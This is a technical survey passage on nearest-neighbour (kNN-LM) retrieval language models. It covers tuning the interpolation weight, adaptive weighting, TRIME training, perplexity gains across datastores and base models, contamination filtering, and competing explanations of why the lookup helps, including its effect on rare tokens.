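The best λ on WikiText-103 was 0.25, with a datastore built from the base model's own training text. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave a model trained on Wikipedia a datastore of books and tested it on books, the best value was 0.65. The base model is weak on unfamiliar kinds of text, so it helps to give the neighbours more weight. The best λ also rose with the size of the datastore, because a larger datastore is more likely to contain a close match.

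Raising λ makes useful neighbours help more, but it also lowers the correct word's probability further when no neighbour carries that word. In the *Carmen* example, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.65 would raise the final probability from 0.29 to 0.48. But if none of the neighbours had carried *Carmen*, its probability would have fallen from 0.17 to 0.06 at λ = 0.65, compared with 0.13 at λ = 0.25. Both λ and k also affect how much private text can leak from the datastore.

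The value of λ determines how far a prediction moves, but not in which direction. Nishida and colleagues point out that, for any λ above 0, the mixture gives the right token more probability than the base model does whenever the neighbours do. The ideal λ for a single token is therefore 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues calculated that always picking the better of the base model and the neighbours would give a perplexity of 14.23, compared with 19.17 for the best fixed λ and 21.75 for the base model. The fixed λ gets only about a third of the possible gain, though no real system could get all of it, because the choice requires knowing the right token in advance.

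Nearly all published values of λ come from tuning for perplexity. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, suspect that these values may be wrong for generating text. They suggest varying λ with the context, for example by using the neighbours only when their distribution is heavily concentrated on a few words.

### A weight that follows the quality of the match

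The small network that He and colleagues used to skip lookups also predicted the weight λ for each token, but it had to do so before the search, without seeing the neighbours. Drozdov and colleagues set λ after the search, based on the similarity between the query and its nearest neighbour. λ then reflects how good the best match is, which the softmax discards.

Their method needs no training. They sorted the validation queries by the similarity of the nearest neighbour and split the list into equal-sized buckets. For each bucket they tried every λ from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and kept the best. At test time, each query uses the λ of the bucket that its nearest neighbour's similarity falls into. The system runs at about the same speed as an ordinary kNN-LM.

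More buckets mean more settings, which increases the risk of fitting quirks of the validation text. To choose the number, Drozdov and colleagues set the boundaries and weights on one half of the validation text and measured perplexity on the other half. With one bucket, the ordinary fixed λ, perplexity was 17.091 on the first half and 14.989 on the second. With 32 buckets it was 16.629 and 14.722. With 128 it fell to 16.619 on the first half but rose to 14.724 on the second. They chose 32 buckets and recomputed the weights on the whole validation text.

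On the WikiText-103 test set, perplexity fell from 16.12 with the fixed λ to 15.50, a 3.8% improvement. This also beat the 15.79 that Khandelwal and colleagues had reached by adding a cache of recent words. On PG-19, a collection of older books, perplexity fell by less than 1%, from 43.93 to 43.58.

The varying λ also makes short lists of neighbours more useful. On the validation text, 64 neighbours with a varying λ gave a perplexity of 15.90, better than the 16.06 from 1,024 neighbours with a fixed λ. Drozdov and colleagues tried sorting the queries by shared words instead, comparing the last 32 tokens of the query's context with those of the stored context. Sorting by shared words was slightly worse with 1,024 neighbours (15.76 against 15.72) but better with a single neighbour (16.38 against 16.63).

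Much of the gain on Wikipedia depends on near-copies of the test text. Drozdov and colleagues rebuilt the datastore without any passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the evaluation text. Test perplexity was then 18.05 with the fixed λ and 18.03 with the varying λ. This method will probably help little with documents that rarely repeat each other.

### Training the base model for the lookup

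In an ordinary kNN-LM, the base model is trained without taking the lookup into account. Its hidden states happen to work as keys, but nothing in training pushed contexts with the same next token closer together. Zhong and colleagues' method, TRIME (training with in-batch memories), trains the model for the lookup by pushing such contexts together.

TRIME adds a second part to each token's usual score. Models train on batches, which are groups of text segments processed together, and every position in the batch can serve as a small temporary datastore for the others. The score of a token w after a context c is

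score(w) = exp(E_w · f(c)) + sum of exp(g(c) · g(c_j) / √n) over the stored positions j whose next token is w

Here E_w is the model's vector for the token, f(c) is the output of the last layer, g(c) is the input to the last feed-forward network, and n is the length of g(c). Dividing each score by the sum of the scores over the vocabulary gives the probabilities. Training on this formula pulls the current context's vector towards those of contexts with the same next token and away from the others. If the right token doesn't follow any other position in the batch, the sum for that token is empty and only its own vector can raise its score.

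The temporary datastore has to resemble the real one, which is thousands of times larger. A batch of random segments would contain few good neighbours, so Zhong and colleagues grouped segments that share many words. They started from a random segment, found the 20 most similar ones by BM25, a standard measure of keyword overlap, and added the most similar unused one to the batch. They then repeated the step from that segment. The model also tended to rely on earlier words in its own segment and neglect the other segments, so the researchers hid those earlier words 90% of the time during training.

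Zhong and colleagues tested these choices with the model of 7 million weights, whose validation perplexity was 41.50 with the full method. It rose to 45.15 when training adjusted only the current context's vector and not the stored ones, to 45.71 with random batches, and to 54.33 when training never hid the earlier words. Training was also unstable unless the first 5% of updates used the ordinary objective.

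At test time, TRIME retrieves 1,024 neighbours from a full datastore, as usual. The similarity scores are then distributed differently than in training, so Zhong and colleagues still mix in a separate kNN distribution with its own temperature and a weight λ. TRIME therefore has one more temperature to tune than a plain kNN-LM.

The table gives their WikiText-103 test results for a model of 247 million weights.

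| System | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary training | 18.70 | 3,600 |
| TRIME training with earlier words only, no datastore | 17.76 | 3,600 |
| kNN-LM with a cache of recent words | 16.23 | 300 |
| TRIME with a datastore | 15.41 | 300 |

These runs used estimated distances. With exact distances, TRIME reached 15.37 and the corresponding kNN-LM 15.79, an advantage about half as large as with estimated distances. Better retrieval seems to explain only part of TRIME's advantage. In the small model, the share of positions where the nearest neighbour had the right next token rose from 25.8% to 27.6%, and the share for the top 1,024 barely changed.

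The benefit carried over to a different kind of text. Zhong and colleagues took models trained on Wikipedia, gave them a datastore of books and tested them on other books. Perplexity was 53.98 for the ordinary base model alone, 32.87 for the kNN-LM with a cache and 27.84 for TRIME.

Unlike a plain kNN-LM, TRIME can't use an existing model as it is. Zhong and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and the largest had 247 million weights, so their results don't show how much a modern model would gain.

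## Measuring the gain in perplexity

Khandelwal and colleagues lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, a fall of 13.6%, by adding a lookup to a model with 247 million weights. The typical probability of the right token (the inverse of perplexity) rose from 5.4% to 6.2%. Percentage reductions in perplexity make such gains easier to compare, because base models start from very different perplexities.

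### The same text for training and lookup

The datastore behind this result held only the base model's training text. The best earlier perplexity that Khandelwal and colleagues list for a model trained on the same collection was 17.40. Adding a cache of recent words to the kNN-LM brought perplexity down to 15.79, which is 15.3% below the base model's. Adding the cache to the base model without the datastore gave 18.27.

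"Generalization through Memorization" repeated the experiment with 700 million tokens of books, to check that encyclopedia articles were not unusually well suited to the method. Test perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89, or 8.4%. On the validation books, which were used for tuning, it fell from 14.75 to 14.20, or 3.7%. Both sets consist of whole books, so the gain probably depends a good deal on which books they contain, and a percentage from a single test set is a rough figure.

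### Lookup in place of training

If a lookup helps with text the model has already trained on, it might also replace some of the training. Khandelwal and colleagues trained one model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and another of the same size on all 2.87 billion tokens. They then gave the first model a datastore built from all 2.87 billion.

| System | Test perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
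| Trained on 100 million tokens | 19.59 | |
| Trained on about 3 billion tokens | 15.17 | −22.6% |
| Trained on 100 million, with a datastore of about 3 billion | 13.73 | −29.9% |

Looking up the extra text lowered perplexity more than training on it did. Looking up a random sample of 1.6 billion entries was enough to beat the model trained on all the text.

Both models had 247 million weights, and Khandelwal and colleagues tuned only the number of training updates for the larger collection, doubling it. A bigger network would probably have learned more from the 3 billion tokens, so the comparison favours the lookup in this respect. Khandelwal and colleagues also give no result for the fully trained model with its own datastore, so the experiment doesn't show how much a lookup adds after long training.

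### A new kind of text

A model trained only on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Adding a datastore of books cut this by 41%, to 20.47, without changing the weights. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so the datastore closed a little under two thirds of the gap between the two models. The improvement was 14 points, not the 23 given in one of the paper's captions, which is the size of the whole gap.

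When a model can be trained further on the new text, this tends to lower perplexity more than a lookup does. GPT-2 is a convenient test case because its developers left Wikipedia out of its training text. In *MLP Memory*, further training on WikiText-103 cut the perplexity of GPT-2 large by 34%, from 15.81 to 10.43, and adding a lookup then cut it by another 9.6%. Nishida and colleagues gave the larger GPT-2 XL a lookup without further training, and its perplexity fell by 25%, from 14.37 to 10.74.

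Some developers avoid training on a text for legal reasons and want to keep it in a datastore instead. *SILO Language Models* (2023) tested this with models trained only on public-domain or permissively licensed text. It compared them with Pythia, which was trained on a much broader collection that includes all the kinds of text in the test. The table shows validation perplexities for models of about 1.3 billion weights.

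| Test text | SILO model | With lookup | Pythia | With lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18.93 | 14.10 (−26%) | 9.00 | 8.50 (−6%) |
| Emails from the company Enron | 14.66 | 6.70 (−54%) | 7.58 | 4.99 (−34%) |
| Descriptions of medical research grants | 19.35 | 14.95 (−23%) | 11.20 | 11.20 (0%) |

The lookup helped the restricted model far more than it helped Pythia, and on emails the restricted model with a lookup outperformed Pythia without one. Emails were also the only text on which the lookup helped Pythia much. A lookup is therefore most useful on private correspondence, the kind of text whose owners would be harmed most by a leak.

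### The size of the datastore

Perplexity keeps falling as the datastore grows, at every size researchers have tried. Khandelwal and colleagues saw no levelling off at 3 billion entries.

The shape of the curve relating the gain to datastore size is less certain. Xu and colleagues got a nearly straight line up to their full datastore of 150 million entries, 5% of which was already enough to help. In the SILO experiments the gain grew with the logarithm of the datastore's size, so each doubling gave about the same improvement, and entries added to a large datastore helped less than entries added to a small one. The curve was steeper when the test text was unlike the base model's training text.

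Shao, He and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on much larger collections in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. They put three retrieved passages in the prompt, as RAG does. With 1.4 trillion tokens to search, the perplexity of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 fell from 4.09 to 3.50 on web text and from 7.18 to 6.57 on scientific papers. Perplexity was still falling at the largest size tested.

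*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) keeps the kNN-LM's mixing step but replaces the vector search with exact matching. It finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in a reference collection, and counts which tokens followed it there. With 360 billion reference tokens, the perplexity of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 fell from 4.65 to 4.20 (9.7%), and with 1.8 trillion it fell to 3.95 (15%). A lookup can therefore still help a large model, but in this case it needed a collection thousands of times larger than WikiText-103.

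### Stronger base models gain less

Xu and colleagues added the same kind of lookup to four models in the GPT-2 family, with 82 million to 774 million weights, and tested them on WikiText-103.

| Base model | Alone | With lookup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 18.25 | 14.84 | −18.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 14.84 | 12.55 | −15.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 11.55 | 10.37 | −10.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 10.56 | 9.76 | −7.6% |

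The gain shrinks steadily as the model improves. The models in the table had probably already trained on WikiText-103, which would explain why Nishida and colleagues still got a 25% gain with the even larger GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 large's perplexity of 10.56 is close to the 10.43 in *MLP Memory* after such training, and far from the 15.81 of the model as released.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with exact matching. Their lookup lowered perplexity by 32% for a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion weights, but by only 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion. GPT-Neo, unlike GPT-2, had been trained on the reference collection. Within each family of models, the gain fell as size increased. Predicting the gain therefore requires knowing the base model's training data as well as its size.

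Geng and colleagues tried both of their datastores (general text and mathematics) with three more recent models, on Wikipedia text and on mathematics.

| Base model | Test text | Alone | Matching datastore | Other datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Wikipedia | 10.63 | 9.74 (−8.4%) | 11.33 (+6.6%) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Wikipedia | 9.70 | 9.32 (−3.9%) | 10.37 (+6.9%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Wikipedia | 9.72 | 9.29 (−4.4%) | 10.49 (+7.9%) |
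| Llama 2, 7 billion | Mathematics | 7.90 | 7.23 (−8.5%) | 8.75 (+10.8%) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Mathematics | 5.36 | 5.22 (−2.6%) | 6.03 (+12.5%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Mathematics | 5.64 | 5.59 (−0.9%) | 6.41 (+13.7%) |

Llama 3 gained less than half as much from the lookup as Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, and less than a third as much on mathematics. For Llama 3 and Mistral, the wrong datastore raised perplexity more than the right one lowered it. Part of that increase arose because the smallest interpolation weight Geng and colleagues tried was 0.1, so tuning could not switch the lookup off when it was useless.

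Putting retrieved passages in the prompt seems less likely than a kNN-LM to raise perplexity when the datastore does not match the test text. Shao and colleagues gave Llama 2 nine datastores from single fields, including medicine, program code and mathematics, and none of them raised its perplexity on web text or scientific papers. The model can probably ignore an irrelevant passage, whereas a kNN-LM with a fixed weight mixes in its neighbours even when they are irrelevant.

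Geng and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger base models or larger datastores. Their models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by the standards of 2026. Newer work has mostly moved to designs that train the model and the lookup together. *Co-LMLM* (2026) trains small models to fetch facts from an index. With an index of 2.2 billion entries, these models had lower perplexity than ordinary models trained on the same text: 11.8 instead of 14.4 at 135 million weights, and 10.5 instead of 14.0 at 360 million. The reduction was greater for the larger model (25%, compared with 18%), but two small sizes are too few to establish a trend.

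### Near-copies of the test text

A lookup easily improves perplexity when the datastore contains a near-copy of the passage being predicted. Much of the improvement on WikiText-103 comes from such near-copies. When Drozdov and colleagues filtered out stored passages that shared eight consecutive words with the test text, the ordinary kNN-LM's gain over the base model fell from 13.6% to 3.2%.

Nishida and colleagues measured the gain on harder test text. They ranked the documents in the training collection by the share of their one- to four-token sequences that occurred only once in the collection. They used the documents with the highest shares as new validation and test sets and put the rest in the datastore. The gain for GPT-2 XL dropped from 25% on the standard test set to 9.4% on the new one, where the datastore lookup lowered perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68.

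Eight shared words is a strict limit, because otherwise different documents often have that much in common. Shao and colleagues compared several filters for their prompt-based system. An earlier method removed a document only if at least 80% of its 13-word sequences matched those of the test text, which let some nearly identical documents through, so they also removed any document that shared 32 consecutive words with the test text. Perplexity looked much better with no filter and got worse as the filters became stricter, so they concluded that most of the gain comes from shared wording. Some of the gain remained even with the eight-word limit.

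How strictly to filter repeated text depends on the purpose of the test. Liu and colleagues ask whether an identical sentence is contamination or a quotation that would also appear in real use. A law firm's contracts repeat each other, so a test that removes every repeated clause would understate the lookup's benefit there. For a system meant to handle new material, the gain measured after filtering is the better guide. Reporting the gain with and without the filter serves both cases.

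### Other conditions for a fair test

Each document should go entirely into the datastore, the tuning set or the test set. If a document is split, the part in the datastore can supply names and phrases that help predict the rest, and real users' documents would lack that help. Khandelwal and colleagues held out whole articles and whole books for this reason.

The base model may also have trained on the test text, since most recent models have probably trained on Wikipedia, including the articles in the WikiText-103 test set. This lowers the base model's perplexity, so the lookup seems less useful than it would be on unfamiliar text. Liu and colleagues also tested on documents written after the cut-off date of their reference collection, which guards against copies of the test text in the collection. To guard against memorization by the base model too, the documents must be newer than its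 training text.

For a fair comparison, both systems also need the same amount of preceding text. Khandelwal and colleagues scored 512 tokens at a time on WikiText-103 and gave the model up to 2,560 tokens of preceding text. A base model with less context would have a higher perplexity, which would inflate the gain.

Comparing the perplexities of models with different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, requires a common unit. Geng and colleagues reported perplexity per word. They summed the negative log probabilities of all the tokens, divided by the number of words rather than tokens, and exponentiated the result. If a text has 1.3 tokens per word, a perplexity of 6 per token becomes 6 to the power 1.3, or about 10.3 per word.

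This conversion also changes the percentages. At 1.3 tokens per word, a 5% fall per token becomes a fall of about 6.5% per word, so the gains for Llama 3 and Mistral would be even smaller on the scale that most other studies use. Liu and colleagues instead divide the fall in perplexity by the gap between the original perplexity and 1, the perfect score. By that measure, their 9.7% gain for the largest Llama 2 becomes 12%.

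## Why the lookup lowers perplexity

Perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability that a system gives each true next token, so what matters is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Let r be the neighbours' probability for the true token divided by the base model's. Mixing in the neighbours with weight λ changes the token's log probability by

ln(1 − λ + λr)

The result is in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. The largest possible loss is −ln(1 − λ), or 0.288 nats at λ = 0.25, which occurs when no neighbour has the true token, so r is 0. Gains can be much larger. If the neighbours give the true token ten times the base model's probability, the gain is 1.18 nats. If they give it a tenth, the loss is only about 0.25 nats.

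The table applies the formula, with λ = 0.25, to five examples that Khandelwal and colleagues published.

| True next word | Base model | Neighbours | Mixture | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *honour* | 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.27 | +2.37 |
| *development* | 0.124 | 0.998 | 0.34 | +1.02 |
| *develops* | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.013 | +0.62 |
| *Carmen* | 0.167 | 0.624 | 0.28 | +0.52 |
| *1998* | 0.503 | 0.959 | 0.62 | +0.20 |
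| Any word that no neighbour carries | p | 0 | 0.75 × p | −0.29 |

In the passage about the New Zealand rugby tour, the word *development* follows "a significant impact on the". The neighbours assign it a probability of 0.998 and the base model 0.124, so with a weight of 0.25 on the neighbours, the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.34. Over the whole WikiText-103 test set, perplexity falls from 18.65 to 16.12, an average gain of only ln(18.65 ÷ 16.12) = 0.146 nats per token. The gain on one token like *development* offsets the losses on three tokens that the neighbours miss completely. The gain on *honour*, whose nearest neighbour was an almost identical sentence about Anzac Day, offsets the losses on eight. Perplexity can therefore fall even though the base model assigns the correct token a higher probability than the neighbours do at most positions.

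The same arithmetic holds for any second predictor. It explains why the mixture tolerates bad neighbours, but not why stored text gives large gains, especially when the base model has already trained on that text.

### The explanation of 2019

Khandelwal and colleagues conjectured that a transformer learns similar representations for similar contexts. They suggested that it is also large enough to memorise its training text, but that learning to do so makes its representations generalise less well. In their account, a datastore helps because it memorises the text outside the weights, without changing the representations.

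*Generalization through Memorization: Nearest Neighbor Language Models* tested a simpler substitute for the datastore, an n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting what followed the same few words in the training text. Many of the rare patterns that the lookup helped with, such as names, are rare word sequences, which counts might capture. Mixing an n-gram model with the base model improved validation perplexity by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the lookup. The paper concluded that the system needs the learned representation to recognise similar contexts that are worded differently.

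That result holds for a collection of 103 million tokens. Liu and colleagues gained more from exact matching, but they used collections thousands of times larger and allowed matches of any length.

The other substitute was a network that had memorised the training text. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a transformer without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. The transformer's training loss fell to zero, so it could predict every token it had been trained on. On validation text its perplexity was 28.59, much worse than the ordinary model's 17.96. Mixing the two models gave a perplexity just 0.1 lower than the ordinary model's.

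In a later, more extreme version of this test, Xu and colleagues took a trained base model, removed dropout and continued training for 92 or 129 more passes over the text. The resulting models had perplexities of about 1,700 and 9,000 alone, and mixing either one with the base model lowered perplexity only from 21.75 to 21.73. Choosing the better of the two models at each token would have lowered it to about 17.8, so the memorising models did make some useful predictions. Their other predictions were too poor for mixing with a fixed weight to help much.

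These two experiments make it unlikely that the lookup works simply by remembering the training text. They support the conjecture mostly by elimination, since neither varies the quality of the representations while keeping everything else the same.

### The datastore as a second output layer

Xu and colleagues started from a similarity between the two halves of a kNN-LM. The base model predicts by comparing the current context's vector with one stored vector per token, and the lookup compares a context vector with one stored vector per position in the text. The datastore is therefore like a huge output layer with many vectors for each token. They wrote both halves in one equation:

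P = (1 − λ) · softmax(W_sm · h_sm) + λ · M · softmax(mask-to-k(W_ds ⊗ h_ds) / τ)

The first term is the base model, where W_sm holds the token vectors and h_sm is the output of the last layer. In the second term, W_ds holds the datastore's keys, h_ds is the query, and ⊗ measures the similarity between them. The function mask-to-k sets all but the k best scores to minus infinity, which gives those entries a probability of zero. τ is the temperature, and the matrix M adds up the probabilities of entries that share a next token.

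Written this way, the two halves differ in only a few respects, and each can be tested separately.

| Part of the calculation | Base model | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Stored vectors | 33,000, one per token | About 150 million, one per position |
| Vector for the current context | Output of the last layer | Input to the last feed-forward network |
| Similarity | Inner product | Negative squared distance |
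| Vectors that count | All | The 1,024 nearest |
| Temperature | 1 | Tunable |

To test the choice of vector, Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a small trainable matrix. Like the base model's own matrix, it had one vector per token. They started it from random numbers and trained it to predict the next token with the rest of the model frozen, then mixed its predictions with the base model's. The table compares this matrix with real datastores, all using the inner product.

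| Second predictor | Perplexity alone | Mixed with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model only) | 21.75 | |
| Datastore, input to the last feed-forward network | Infinite | 19.10 |
| Trained matrix, same input | 22.58 | 20.35 |
| Datastore, output of the last layer | Infinite | 21.10 |
| Trained matrix, same output | 20.92 | 20.69 |

The matrix that reads the input to the last feed-forward network predicts worse than the base model alone, but mixing their predictions works better than using either. Xu and colleagues found that the mixture recovers 55% of the lookup's gain. They conclude that much of the benefit comes from combining predictions made from two different layers, which requires no stored text. The matrix adds about 34 million weights, while the datastore takes about 300 GB.

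Part of the 55% that the substitute recovers may come from extra training of the output matrix rather than from the second layer's different representation of the text. In the last row of the table, retraining that matrix on the same vector that the base model uses lowered perplexity by 0.83 points, so the original output layer could probably have been better.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the other half of the gain comes from the datastore's size. The datastore holds about 5,000 times as many vectors as the vocabulary has tokens, and one vector per token may be too few for a word with several meanings. They trained matrices with two to nine vectors per token. With the better input, the mixed perplexity stayed between 20.4 and 20.7, no better than with a single vector. Giving more vectors to frequent or difficult tokens didn't help, and neither did compressing the datastore into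 a few clusters per token, but results with the real datastore kept improving as it grew. They suspect that the trained vectors for a token end up almost identical, while stored contexts remain distinct.

### Approximate neighbours, exact distances

Xu and colleagues separated the search index's two kinds of error, wrong neighbours and estimated distances, by searching the full keys exhaustively.

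| Neighbours | Distances | Best λ | Perplexity at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Estimated | 0.271 | 19.17 |
| Approximate | Exact | 0.176 | 19.67 |
| Exact | Exact | 0.172 | 19.74 |

Errors in finding neighbours and in estimating distances both seem to help here, although exact distances had lowered perplexity in 2019. That conflict disappeared on the full datastore once Xu and colleagues tuned the temperature. The best combination in those tests was neighbours from the approximate index with exact distances, which the 2019 system also used. With only 5% of the datastore, estimated distances remained slightly better even after tuning.

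Even at the best temperature, exact neighbours did somewhat worse than approximate ones. Xu and colleagues explain this as regularisation: a little noise keeps the lookup from fitting the base model's training text too closely. Approximate neighbours worked better for longer tokens and for tokens that occur next to many different words, while exact neighbours worked better for *Francisco* and *Jersey*, whose adjacent words are very predictable. Shortening the keys with principal component analysis, as He and colleagues did, also slightly improved perplexity, which fits the same explanation.

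The size of this effect is uncertain. Xu and colleagues attribute a 2.6% improvement to approximation, but that matches the difference between the first and last rows of the table (0.56 points, or 2.6% of the base model's 21.75), where the temperature was still 1. The difference is smaller after tuning. For an engineer, the practical advice is to compute exact distances where the hardware allows it and skip the exhaustive search.

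### Explanations that failed their tests

Xu and colleagues tested several other ideas and found little support for them.

One possible explanation is that the lookup helps by concentrating probability on a few tokens. Researchers tested this by keeping only the base model's 32 to 1,024 most probable tokens, setting the rest to zero, and mixing the result with the ordinary prediction at various temperatures, but perplexity did not improve. Restricting the base model's predictions to the tokens found by the lookup, while ignoring their distances, gained at most 0.5 points. The distances evidently matter as well as the list of tokens.

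A datastore searched by inner product worked as well as one searched by distance, so the gain probably does not come from combining these two measures of similarity. The gain also did not depend on a token's position in the model's context window or in the article.

They also examined a geometric weakness of output layers. If a token's vector lies inside the shape formed by the other tokens' vectors, the base model can never rank that token first, but a lookup could. No token was in this position in either their own model or the 2019 model.

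Label softening was a more plausible explanation. Ordinary training treats the word that came next as the only right answer, whereas the neighbours' probabilities are spread over several words. Xu and colleagues trained a new model on the base model's own probabilities, which are also spread over several words, but mixing its predictions with the base model's didn't help. Training an extra output matrix directly on the mixture's loss didn't help either. The soft-label test didn't check whether the neighbours' probabilities would make better training targets than the base model's. Later work on networks that imitate the lookup suggests that they do.

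Finally, the ordinary benefit of averaging two models may explain some of the gain, but the datastore also contributes something that another copy of the model doesn't. Xu and colleagues mixed the base model with a second copy trained from a different random start and got a perplexity of 18.94, slightly better than the 19.10 from the lookup. They then compared equal-sized groups of models, with and without a lookup as one of the members. Even in groups of four, those that included the lookup did considerably better than those made only of language models.

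### Near-copies and looser matches

The datastore's contribution depends on the kind of text. Drozdov and colleagues sorted the WikiText-103 validation tokens into 20 equal groups by how similar the nearest neighbour was to the query. The lookup improved perplexity most in the groups with the closest matches. Sorting by shared words gave similar results.

Their eight-word filter, which took away most of the gain on Wikipedia, made little difference on books:

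| Test text | Base model | Full datastore | Filtered datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 (−13.6%) | 18.05 (−3.2%) |
| Books (PG-19) | 50.95 | 43.93 (−13.8%) | 44.97 (−11.7%) |

In both cases the datastore held the base model's own training text. The book examples show how a looser match can help. In a passage by Thoreau, the narrator floats down the Rhine's "historic" *stream*. The next word in the nearest neighbour was *French*, but the 42nd neighbour came from a book about Canada in which small boats make their way up a "majestic" *stream*. The two sentences share no long phrase. Such matches fit the 2019 conjecture better than the Wikipedia results do, because a search for identical wording would miss them.

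For text that the base model has already trained on, the best-supported explanation therefore has two parts. The gain from combining predictions from two layers needs no datastore, and was about half the total in Xu and colleagues' model. The rest comes from stored passages that resemble the test text, mainly near-copies on Wikipedia and looser matches in books. The proportions will vary. On Wikipedia, Drozdov and colleagues' filtered lookup gained only 3.2%, about half of the 6.4% that Xu and colleagues got from the trained matrix, though the two studies used different base models.

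### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues read cases in which the neighbours did much better than the base model, and from these they formed the view that the lookup helps most with rare patterns. Such cases can show how a lookup helps, but not how often it helps with rare words or how often it hurts.

Drozdov and colleagues measured how much the lookup lowered perplexity for each part of speech on WikiText-103. Every category improved, and the gains were largest for those the base model predicted worst, which were adjectives, adverbs, nouns, numbers, proper nouns and verbs. The lookup lowered perplexity on adjectives by 16.3% from the base model's 105.37, but adjectives improved much less on books. Names and facts therefore account for only part of the gain, although part of speech is a rough proxy for rarity.

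Nishida and colleagues tested the effect of token rarity directly, using GPT-2 XL with a datastore of 117 million tokens and their harder WikiText-103 test set. They counted how often each test token occurred in the datastore, then compared the average probability assigned to the token using the neighbours with the average from the base model.

For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences, the neighbours' probability was lower on average than the base model's, and the difference was largest below 1,000 occurrences. Above 100,000, the neighbours' probability matched or exceeded the base model's. Results looked similar by frequency in the base model's training text and for two smaller GPT-2 models. The table gives four examples, with averages over each token's appearances in the test text.

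| Token | Occurrences in the datastore | Neighbours | Base model | Share of lookups that found the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *intoxicated* | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| *FreeBSD* | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| *recommendation* | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| *song* | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

Rare tokens have few keys in the datastore, and those keys are more scattered. The nearest neighbour of an entry with a very rare token usually had a different token as its value. So even when the search finds an entry with the right token, the entries around it hold other tokens and get most of the weight.

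Nishida and colleagues also tested whether the lookup helps with rare contexts, as opposed to rare next words. They counted how often the one to five words before each test token occurred in the datastore, and found that the neighbours and the base model followed similar trends at all frequencies. A context's frequency was almost uncorrelated with the frequency of the word that followed it.

Nishida and colleagues conclude that the lookup makes predictions of rare tokens worse. Their averages support a narrower claim, because they averaged probabilities, while perplexity averages log probabilities. Suppose a rare token occurs twice in a test. The base model gives it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and the neighbours give it 0 and 0.3. The neighbours' average is lower (0.15 against 0.255). But mixing at λ = 0.25 lowers the log probability of the first occurrence by 0.29 nats and raises that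 of the second by 2.11, so perplexity on this token improves a great deal. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that the two averages differ, though they expect similar trends. Measuring the average change in log probability for each frequency band would settle the question.

Rare tokens also have little influence on overall perplexity. Tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in the datastore make up 13% of the text in the harder test set and 8% in the standard set. Tokens with 100,000 or more occurrences make up 44% of both. A lookup could therefore do badly on rare tokens and still lower perplexity by improving predictions of common ones.

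Individual cases can show the opposite of the average pattern. In examples from *Memory Decoder*, the base model assigned the surname *Jacobi* a probability of 0.0012 and the neighbours assigned it 0.094, while for the common word *on* the base model assigned 0.455 and the neighbours 0.081. Like the 2019 examples, these were chosen to illustrate a point.

### Grammar in sentences with rare words

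*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, published in August 2026, seems at first to conflict with Nishida and colleagues. It tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The pairs cover subject-verb agreement, questions with words such as *who* and *what*, and relative clauses. The study groups the pairs by the average frequency of their content words in the model's training text, where above 10,000 is high and below 1,000 is low.

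It uses two base models, GPT-2 XL and a 124-million-parameter model trained on 50 million words chosen to resemble what a young child hears. Each lookup retrieves 16 neighbours and has a weight of 0.25. The table gives the change in accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Base model | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on child-like text | +0.140 (0.115 to 0.166) | −0.013 (−0.030 to 0.004) |
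| GPT-2 XL | +0.153 (0.125 to 0.182) | +0.017 (0.002 to 0.033) |

The largest improvement was GPT-2 XL's on relative clauses with rare words, where accuracy rose from 0.41, worse than guessing, to 0.70. With common words it rose from 0.89 to 0.95. The lookup narrowed the difference between rare and common words for every type of sentence but never removed it. Using 16 neighbours also worked better on rare words than using 1 or 1,024.

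The lookup could produce these results and still be poor at predicting rare words, because the test compares two sentences. If the same rare noun follows the same words in both, the lookup retrieves the same neighbours, and any loss on the noun cancels out. The result then depends on the model's preference where the sentences differ, often between two forms of a verb. A datastore can help there by supplying sentences with the right structure, even if it has hardly any examples of the noun.

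The study's other experiments support the same conclusion. When the keys came from word vectors that ignore word order (GloVe and fastText), the lookup mostly did no better than the base model and often did worse. Among the hidden-state neighbours, sequences with the same grammatical structure as the test sentence helped most. Even a random choice among these did better than the most similar sequences without that structure. These results support the 2019 conjecture more directly than the memorisation tests did, since the hidden states hold information about structure that simple word similarity leaves out. But the separation between structure and word similarity isn't perfect, and the test covers only controlled English sentences.

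Lookups can improve grammatical judgements in sentences that contain rare words, and can help predict individual names when the datastore has a close match. But nobody has shown that they improve the prediction of rare next tokens in general, and the best measurements so far suggest that the neighbours are usually worse than the base model at this.

### Text the base model has not seen

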